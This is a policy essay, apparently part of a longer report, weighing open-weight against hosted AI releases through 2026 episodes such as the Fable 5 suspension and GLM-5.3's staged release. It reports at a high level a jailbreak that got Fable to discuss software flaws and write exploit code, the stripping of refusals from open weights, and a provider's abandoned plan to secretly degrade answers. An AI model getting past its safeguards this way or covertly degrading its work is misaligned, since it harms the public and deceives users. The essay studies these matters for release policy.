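Seger and colleagues' test counts only the benefits that require publication, so most complaints about over-refusal are weak arguments for open release. Anthropic could let Fable explain protein without publishing anything. Patro needed a classifier that flagged fewer harmless requests, and the students in the security competition needed a way to prove who they were. Their complaints are good arguments for better filtering.

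Confidentiality is a stronger argument for local models. An organisation with secret data and no time to negotiate with a provider can keep that data private by running a model locally, a benefit that no hosted filter can offer, however accurate. DeGrazia makes this case in *When Frontier Models Say No* for forensic investigators, who often have to process huge volumes of private data. She teaches a course on local models, so she has a stake in them, but she also recommends hosted models when they suit the job better.

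Many organisations could not have done what Hugging Face did, because they lack the hardware and staff. Cisco Talos notes that buying suitable chips can take months. It suggests renting private capacity, or using hosted models for most work and automatically passing refused requests to a smaller model that the organisation controls. It also proposes that firms in an industry share one model. Each option gives up some of the benefit. Renting means trusting another company with the data, and a shared model may be overloaded when an attack hits the whole industry at once. All these options depend on somebody having published a capable model, so open weights can help even organisations that never download them.

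A developer could instead give the weights privately to vetted defenders. This would let them keep their data in house without making the model public, but the model would stay private only until the weights leaked. The approach might work for a few national agencies, but not for thousands of hospitals and schools.

This justifies publishing some capable models, but the Hugging Face case does not show that developers should publish their most powerful ones. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models but was good enough, because going through 17,000 log entries takes patience and reasonable technical knowledge more than exceptional ability. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was more dangerous because it was better at building attacks, but that extra skill may have added little to its value for reading logs. If so, developers could wait before publishing a stronger model, and defenders would lose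 little as long as they had an adequate one.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) warns that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had failed it. It could have tried an American open-weight model, but those are usually smaller, and a weaker model might have missed things. A government that restricts open models should therefore check that defenders still have one good enough for this work.

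The same reasoning applies to people whose requests are awkward but not technical, such as a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning scene or a teenager with a question about sex. Filters can block their requests too, and some will prefer not to ask a company that keeps records. But a small model that runs on a laptop can write a murder scene, and several such models have been public for years.

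## Defence, outside scrutiny and dependence on providers

Over-refusal is not the only reason people want open weights. Open weights can also help defenders, let outsiders examine a model without its maker's permission, and limit the power of a few companies and governments over everyone who relies on them. The last reason became easier to argue in June 2026, when a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its best public model worldwide. But open models that trail the best by some months already provide most of these benefits. The case for publishing the best models is weaker, especially in biology, where wide access may well help attackers more than defenders.

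### The open letter and Anthropic's answer

The open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July 2026 initially had 25 signatories, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. By 3 August it had more than 270, according to its published text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining.

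The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. In their view, defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

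Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

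So neither side wants a blanket ban on open weights. They disagree about what should happen while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The signatories want evidence of harm before restrictions, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Amodei wants test results before release. The signatories' rule suits harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, because a government can still act after the first cases. It suits epidemics badly, unless "demonstrated" includes what a model does in a laboratory test.

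### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models could put useful pressure on prices. Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly fears a government that decides which models a company may sell.

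Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* notes that Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public and that cheap Chinese models seemed bad for its business. David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect that business, which Amodei denied. But the alternatives Amodei proposes, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would slow the Chinese firms that compete with Anthropic on price. Chip controls would also hurt Nvidia by limiting its sales in China, which Huang has described as a potential $50 billion market.

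Krikorian (2026) reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. If the figures are right, customers of closed models pay roughly 12 times as much for each unit of work, although some of the work closed models do is presumably harder.

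Signing a letter takes little effort, so the companies' next actions are a little more informative. On 27 July Nvidia and more than 30 other firms formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open security tools. Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI did not join. Meanwhile, Huang went to Washington to lobby. Shepard and Eastland mention in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* a planned meeting with Senator Mark Warner, who had himself just called for mandatory tests.

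A company's own choice about release is therefore a poor guide to the public interest, though this doesn't make either side wrong. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, explains that a company may restrict too much if it earns money from restricted access, since it isn't harmed when outside defenders lack access. It may publish too much if it wants to attract developers or undercut a rival, since the harm from misuse falls on others.

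### When wide access helps defenders

The signatories' argument is strongest for software. A model that can help an attacker find a flaw can also help the program's maintainers find it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. If the maintainers search first and fix everything the model can find, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. Wide access matters because many maintainers are volunteers or small firms that no AI company would think to invite into a private programme. Commey argues that they cover code, languages and local set-ups that a central team would miss.

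Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats the speed of repair as their main bottleneck. It describes the most credible near-term use of open models as handling parts of the job, such as first-pass filtering, drafting patches, and analysing private code that cannot go to an outside company. A cheap model can add to the work if it reports many flaws that do not exist.

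Organisations that update their systems slowly benefit least. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about such organisations, cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn. He expects AI to help people design safer systems, but also to give defenders more numerous and more complicated products to protect, and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws. A water company with fifteen-year-old control software would be exposed to faster discovery immediately, but would get the safer design only when it replaced the software.

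Unreliability also hinders defenders more than attackers. An attacker can run an unreliable tool a hundred times and needs only one success, but a defender who lets it rewrite a hospital's network settings may shut down the hospital. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

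But even if attackers gain more from AI in general, withholding a particular AI model protects people only if it delays the attackers. Commey's paper models mathematically which groups it delays. In the model, each group eventually finds an adequate substitute, for example through theft, a foreign release or access bought through an intermediary. If a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's starting values, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, with almost no substitutes available to opportunistic attackers. For an AI model that is equally useful to everybody, they give the following results after one year.

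| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds the model | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | almost 100 percentage points |

Openly releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who would probably have found something equivalent anyway. It helps opportunists most, and they are also the people most reliably stopped by the safeguards on hosted models. The signatories' argument is therefore good if the main threat is a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded gang, but poor if it is a large number of amateurs.

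Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing at once with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, permanent control was best almost as often as publication with removable safeguards. Anyone certain that one policy is always best is probably relying on an assumption about substitutes or amateurs that nobody has measured.

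Early access doesn't automatically help defenders either. If they need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers find a substitute in three months on average, a defender with a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of being protected in time.

Private programmes also have drawbacks. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than other people get, acknowledges that favouring some security firms may create competition problems. It also notes that independent researchers, whom a vetting scheme is most likely to overlook, have contributed a great deal to cybersecurity. That is a good reason to publish eventually, once the most important repairs are in place.

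The argument from defence is much weaker in biology. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is limited evidence, and the report treats the wider balance between attack and defence as an open question. But biological defence also has less need for wide access to models. Unlike the volunteers who maintain some important software, the people who develop vaccines, watch for outbreaks and check orders for genetic material mostly work for known institutions, which a company can vet.

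### What outsiders can learn from weights

With the weights, a researcher can watch a model's internal activity, fine-tune it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues count this deeper inspection among the main advantages of open models. Researchers who have the weights can also work without the developer's permission. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 and published unflattering results without asking its competitor Z.ai, which could not do the same to Claude. A hosted model can also change in the middle of a study, and Anthropic's abandoned plan to secretly degrade Fable's answers shows that the researcher might not know.

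Many tests don't require publishing a model's weights, however. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its launch. A company could also let selected researchers study the weights on its own computers. But in such arrangements the company picks the researchers and sets the terms, so its harshest critics may never get access. A public body could reduce that problem by choosing the researchers instead.

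Much of the research that needs weights can use a small model. O'Brien and colleagues learned how data filtering resists tampering by studying models far too weak to be dangerous. Small models are less useful for studying abilities or misbehaviour that appear only in the strongest models. For that research, supervised access is the main alternative to publishing the weights.

Open weights also reveal less than the word "open" suggests. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". Without the training data, he says, outsiders cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly it represents different groups. He wants developers to release the weights, the code, and either the data or a thorough, auditable account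 of it. But a developer could publish the account of the data while keeping the weights private, which would provide some of the transparency that critics of closed models ask for without removing safeguards.

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software such as Linux, which runs much of the internet, but faults in a model are harder to correct, and the people using it may not want the correction. Thousands of people read Linux's code, and someone who finds a faulty line can correct it. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so finding a fault in a model's behaviour does not show which numbers to change. Linux users have good reason to install a repair because the flaw endangers them, whereas someone using a model to help with an attack endangers other people and will keep the old version. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* draws a similar contrast.

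The comparison holds better for faults that hurt the user, such as invented facts, bias against some loan applicants, or a hidden instruction planted in training. Users want these repaired, and outsiders with the weights can look for them without the developer's permission.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter containing an export directive that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The directive barred foreign nationals from access to the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it knew of no earlier American use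 of export controls like it.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case Fable also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If so, the order denied attackers nothing they could not get from a model they could download. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, but outsiders have little other evidence. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the letter remained unpublished and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal.

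On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, so a dispute over one borderline case made the filter stricter for users worldwide.

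The episode supports both sides of the debate. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide at very short notice. If the flaw had been a universal jailbreak that gave anyone Mythos's hacking skills, this would have been the right response, and nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 in the same way. But a model can be withdrawn just as easily for a poor reason, and customers had no warning and no way to appeal. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned that an America able to "turn off the switch" from one day to the next would damage both the economies that build on its AI and its own AI companies. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

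The damage in this case was small. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and most customers lost only the difference between a very good model and the best one for 19 days. But a government that can switch off two models by letter can presumably switch off more. It would be better to restrain this power by law. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent and fair process set by statute. Such a law would protect Americans reasonably well, but a hospital in Lyon would still depend on decisions made in Washington, over which it has no influence.

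Krikorian argues that a company's power to revoke access is a weak safeguard because it applies only to the company's own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". The second claim is wrong, since the ShinyHunters affiliates and the rocket builders in Yemen were using Claude when Anthropic banned them. But Krikorian is right that revocation has no effect on people who already run an open model.

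Companies, like governments, can act as gatekeepers. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on highly capable models, now considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Landay worries that a few firms will decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values a model carries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) also warns that gatekeepers could limit access unfairly.

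Competition between hosted services is a partial remedy, because a novelist whom Claude refuses can try ChatGPT. But this remedy is at odds with premise 1, because attackers can switch too. Companies can prevent more misuse by coordinating their rules, but this also leaves people they wrongly refuse with nowhere else to go. An open model gives both those people and attackers an alternative.

### National independence, privacy and cost

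Many governments outside the United States and China already build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their approach, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained from scratch and 4 did both. Without open weights, more than half of these 40 projects would need another starting point for at least some of their work.

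Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so critics such as CFG warn that Europe may be exchanging dependence on America for dependence on China. The new dependence is milder because neither Beijing nor Washington can remotely disable a copy of Kimi K3 on a server in Warsaw, although Beijing can stop its developer, Moonshot, from publishing the next version.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the Commerce Ministry cited the risk that malicious groups would use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, which is close to Amodei's second concern. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N, explains that a model could fall under the controls if it took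 at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's best. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size threshold.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for open-source releases, so it may change little. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that on 16 October China began requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies while it considers the rules. A country that builds on Chinese weights keeps what it has downloaded but has no guarantee of getting later improvements.

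Monitoring directly reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this policy harms its relations with customers. People who run a model locally avoid this monitoring, and smaller open models can easily handle many private tasks, such as summarising medical notes.

The savings from open weights are less certain than their low prices suggest. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that an organisation replaces the provider's fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to Commey, so most organisations would have to use it through a hosting company. They could change hosts, though, if one raised its prices or shut them out.

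### Which benefits need the most capable models

Huang wants "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", meaning models as good as any in existence. But much of the letter he promoted supports a more modest goal. Its signatories recommend saving the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised ones for everything else. Existing open models can already do most of that everyday work.

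| Benefit | Can open models some months behind the best supply it? |
|---|---|
| Private work on one's own machines | Yes, for most tasks |
| A fallback if a hosted model disappears | Yes, with some loss of quality |
| Drafting repairs and sorting reports of flaws | Mostly |
| Research on how models store knowledge and refuse requests | Mostly |
| Finding flaws that only the newest models can find | No, but vetted access can |
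| Studying behaviour that only the strongest models show | No, but supervised access can in part |
| Keeping the strongest abilities out of the hands of a few firms | No |

The first four benefits are an argument against a general ban because they require someone to keep publishing good models, though not the best in the world. A company can provide much of the next two by giving selected people access. Only the last benefit requires publishing the best models, because under any vetting scheme a gatekeeper still decides who gets access.

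Open models do not provide that last benefit today. In October 2026 the eight best models on a leading index were all closed. A lead of a few months matters little for drafting contracts, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in other countries' power grids. Publishing the best models would remove the lead, although the power would be spread unevenly because the largest models are expensive to run. Authoritarian governments would also get them. The abilities that a few firms could abuse if they alone had them, such as breaking into almost any bank, are also among the most dangerous to give to everyone.

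## Conditions a developer can attach to an open release

A developer can release a model in stages, test it against a limit before release, wait until hosted models have been ahead for some time, or publish only a weaker version. It can also put rules in the licence, or keep the weights and let researchers work with them under supervision. Most of these conditions bear on premise 3, the claim that removing safeguards adds substantial harm, because they give defenders time or leave out a dangerous ability. A licence is meant to answer premise 2 by replacing technical limits with legal ones. A developer that offers only supervised access accepts the argument against open release, but uses that access to try to keep some of the benefits of openness.

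None of these conditions keeps a company's filters and monitoring in place once anyone can download the weights, so most of their effect has to come before release. The most useful condition is a test of what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, because without that test the developer can't tell whether the model needs any of the other conditions.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI ran the best-known trial of staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the largest version because it feared malicious use, such as spammers using freshly generated text to get past automated filters. To demonstrate another danger, it fine-tuned a copy to write endless positive or negative product reviews. It published the model in four sizes over nine months.

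| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, had objected that there was no evidence GPT-2 could pose the threats OpenAI described, and later events seem to support her. But OpenAI could not see what people did with private copies. Before each decision to publish a larger model, it also had evidence only about smaller ones.

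One strength of staging a release by size is that users can't restore the missing quality by removing a safeguard. The smallest GPT-2 wrote worse text than the full version. But other people could train a full-sized model themselves, and in August 2019 a group released a replication called OpenGPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding the full GPT-2 protected very little.

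### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by audience instead of by model size. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave it first to selected security partners, then to customers as a hosted service, and published the weights last. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wanted about two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

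Z.ai's reason was that the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than expected, according to company documentation cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on known flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

The delay lasted between 11 and 14 days, depending on which account of its end is correct. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, while KIberblick gives 28 August. Hugging Face's record shows that Z.ai created the *GLM-5.3* repository on the 25th, but a repository can exist before its owner makes it public.

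KIberblick thinks outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in those two weeks. Outsiders cannot see the company's internal work, but they can test the published model. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and would give only verified users the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Only the refusal training came with the weights, and Hugging Face's record shows that Z.ai put no gate on the download. The simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues tried on the published model still got past its refusals most of the time, so if Z.ai spent the two weeks strengthening the refusals, it did not strengthen them enough.

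Two weeks was also too short to help defenders much. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and users then have to install the repair. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but Axios reported this figure on the day of the announcement, so those findings did not result from the delay. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, though scanning helps more when it happens months before the weights are released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy from an American AI company, recommends this kind of support on the grounds that a developer should prepare the world for a model as well as the model itself.

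The delay also didn't leave time for the main outside assessments. If Z.ai had let CAISI start on 14 August and waited a month, the results would probably have been published before the weights.

The delay did give public notice, since anyone running a network could learn on 14 August that a much better hacking tool would soon be free to download. It also set a precedent, though Wagner is not a neutral judge of it, because Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their best hacking models. A temporary restriction helps only if defenders or the model's safeguards improve while it lasts, and neither seems to have improved much in those two weeks.

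### The licence

Z.ai released the full GLM-5.3 model, which has 753 billion weights, under a licence listed on its Hugging Face page as "glm-5.3". noze and KIberblick both examined the text and agree that it follows the permissive MIT licence closely, with one added condition. A company that sells access to models and has, together with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with about 320 billion weights, has the MIT licence itself, as GLM-5.2 did. Z.ai had not announced a licence when it launched GLM-5.3, and the two models can be confused in later accounts.

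This clause applies to the wrong companies if its purpose is to prevent misuse. It covers large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have the staff to monitor their customers and reputations to protect. It doesn't affect the start-up that began selling an altered GLM-5.3 in September, or a criminal who runs the model privately. According to noze and KIberblick, the licence does not forbid using the model for attacks. The clause may be more valuable to Z.ai commercially, since it gives the company a say over whether the largest hosting firms can sell its model.

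### The steps of a release test

A delay is more useful when the developer uses it to test the model against a limit. Recent proposals contain most of what such a test needs.

1. Choose the harms and the attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sets its "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Sexual deepfakes are not on the list, although the evidence of harm is clearest there. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* asks developers to describe each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They should write this down before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial.
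2. Set the limit before seeing any results. A developer that sets it afterwards will be tempted to put it just above the model's score.
3. Test the worst version an attacker could make. The testers remove the refusals, fine-tune the model for the harmful task and give it good tools.
4. Compare the result with the best tool the same attackers already have, and also with a fixed baseline, because small additions build up over many releases.
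5. Let outsiders repeat the work before publication, with full access to the weights. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it, so this is possible even across a political divide, though they may need more than two weeks.
6. Decide whether to publish, delay, restrict or withhold the model, and test again after any significant change in its training or tools.

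### Why the shipped version is the wrong one to test

Attackers can modify a published model, but they have to use a hosted model as the company runs it. In an invented example, a developer decides in advance not to publish a model that can complete more than 25% of a set of attack tasks. The test results are below.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model as shipped | 3% |
| With refusals removed | 22% |
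| With refusals removed, fine-tuning and better tools | 34% |
| Best model attackers can already use | 20% |

The shipped model passes easily, and it still passes with its refusals removed. But an attacker could get it to 34%, well above the limit and 14 points above the best alternative. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same distinction: ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a better estimate of the upper bound. It also cites evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow.

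Under the framework, a given ability should also count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. This is sensible if the developer has tested only the version it will ship. If it has already tested the worst that tampering could produce, lowering the limit to allow for tampering would count that risk twice. The lack of user monitoring would still be a reason to lower it somewhat.

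The worst case depends on the attacker's resources. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the whole improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a group with Z.ai's data, skill and computing power could presumably have turned them into something similar. Testers of GLM-5.2 would have had to consider this if they assumed the attacker was a rival AI company, but would have missed it if they assumed a small criminal gang. Almost any model looks dangerous if the attacker has unlimited resources, so the limit means little unless the developer also states what resources it assumed.

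Even a good test can't prove that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can only show danger. It also reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing that month, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A developer that requires proof of safety would therefore never release a strong model, but if it withholds a model only when danger is proven, it would release any model its testers failed to understand. When developers set a limit, they should state in advance what they will do if the test result is unclear.

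### Where the proposals disagree

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations proposed tiers of release in 2025. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai similarly sorts models into three coloured zones, but it differs on who decides.

| | Centre for Future Generations | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous | Open release, which may suit most models | Green: open release, if altered versions would also be acceptable |
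| More dangerous | Downloads for verified researchers, or use in a sandbox | Yellow: staged, gated or hosted release, with added safeguards |
| Most dangerous | Perhaps no safe form of open release | Red: no release until a new evaluation |
| Who sets the thresholds | AI safety institutes, with specialists in each danger | Mostly the developer |

Özcan and colleagues want outsiders to set thresholds because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The framework allows developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk they tolerate. Developers make a holistic judgement of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The framework gives no figures for these. This judgement can include factors that a single score would miss, but a developer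 who wants to release quickly can nearly always conclude that society will cope.

The framework calls for a third-party audit of models that exceed the best closed ones, but only standardised tests for models that match them, so whether GLM-5.3 needs an audit depends on the choice of benchmark. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%, but was far behind at exploiting them, with 54.4% against 78.0%. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not assign it to a zone.

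The yellow zone is for models whose risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards, but some of its options, such as a hosted version, may lead to full publication later, when most of those safeguards stop working. A model should move from yellow to green only because something has changed, for instance because software makers have repaired the flaws the model can find, and not just because time has passed.

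The proposals also describe attackers differently. The framework ranks them in four groups, from ordinary users who download ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. This ranking assumes money and skill go together, but a rich criminal gang may have excellent programmers and no biologist. The threat actor taxonomy can describe such a gang because it rates each attribute separately. However, the framework also considers how the groups interact, since one skilled team can supply all the others with an altered model. A good test would use skilled people to find out what the model can do, then identify which less skilled people would end up with their version. The taxonomy can improve such a test but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, which it leaves to future work along with staged release.

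### Waiting, weaker versions and supervised access

The remaining conditions are easier to apply than a full test, but they depend more on what other developers do.

| Condition | Who can enforce it | If a rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting a set time behind hosted models | The developer, or a government with power over it | The rival's release ends the protection for everyone |
| Publishing only a smaller version | The developer | Attackers who can run the rival's larger model use that |
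| Publishing only a version trained on filtered data | The developer | Attackers use the unfiltered rival |
| Restricting use by licence | The owner of the rights, through the courts | Users who dislike the terms switch |
| Supervised access for researchers | Whoever holds the weights | Researchers can study the rival's weights, and so can attackers |

A waiting rule could allow a developer to publish a model only after hosted models have had the same abilities for a year. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months between hosted and open models in hacking. At that lag, a three-month rule would not delay a typical model, a six-month rule would delay it by at most two months, and a twelve-month rule would delay it by five to eight months. The waiting period also needs a defined start. The restricted release of Mythos Preview would be a good one, because defenders could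 begin repairs then. The public release of a poorly guarded hosted model would be a worse one, because attackers would get access at the same time as defenders.

Delaying an open release doesn't limit how dangerous open models eventually become, since they grow more dangerous at the same pace as hosted ones, only later. The delay also stops working as soon as one developer publishes early. A developer can limit its own losses by promising to wait unless someone else has already published an equally capable model. This is reasonable for one company, but it gives every company that makes the promise a motive to describe a rival's model as equally capable.

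Publishing a smaller version worked for GPT-2 because size and ability rose together, but the two are now more loosely connected. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.3, yet it built a working attack in Anthropic's tests. It also spread faster, with 441,348 downloads by 2 September against 94,403 for the full model, according to noze. Other people can shrink a large model too. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, KIberblick found copies compressed from 1,508 gigabytes to as little as 217, with a marked loss of quality at the smallest sizes. A 467-gigabyte copy would just fit on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. A developer should therefore put the smaller version through the same release test rather than assume it is safe.

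Filtering the training data does more to remove a particular danger than making the model smaller, at least in biology. But a developer that filters when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Moonshot's filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than DeepSeek's model, so attackers could use DeepSeek's instead. The filtering still denied them an unfiltered K3.1 Pro, which would have been better at hacking than either.

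A licence that restricts use depends on someone finding the offender and suing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that restrictions often disappear when people alter a model and upload the result under their own name. Licences work best on hosting companies, which are easy to find. Z.ai could have used its licence clause to require every commercial host of GLM-5.3 to filter and monitor requests. That would have covered far more misuse than a review of a few very large companies, although it would not have reached private users.

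Supervised access depends least on what rivals do, because a developer that keeps its weights private adds none of the harm of publication even if others publish theirs. Özcan and colleagues describe two forms. In one, approved researchers download the weights, much as they can obtain sensitive medical data from UK Biobank. In the other, they work with the model in a sandbox and never receive the weights. The sandbox is safer, since a single leak would turn approved downloads into an open release, as happened when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked early. It also costs more to run, and researchers who cannot take the weights away are less independent of the company. Supervised access suits the study of a few very capable models, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines.

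Sites that distribute models could apply some of these conditions to every developer. The framework suggests that platforms take over tasks such as checking users' identities, and Hugging Face could also ask for test results before it hosts the most capable models. This would remove some of the advantage of publishing carelessly, since developers want a popular site's audience. But a developer rejected by Hugging Face could still use the Chinese platform ModelScope or its own servers.

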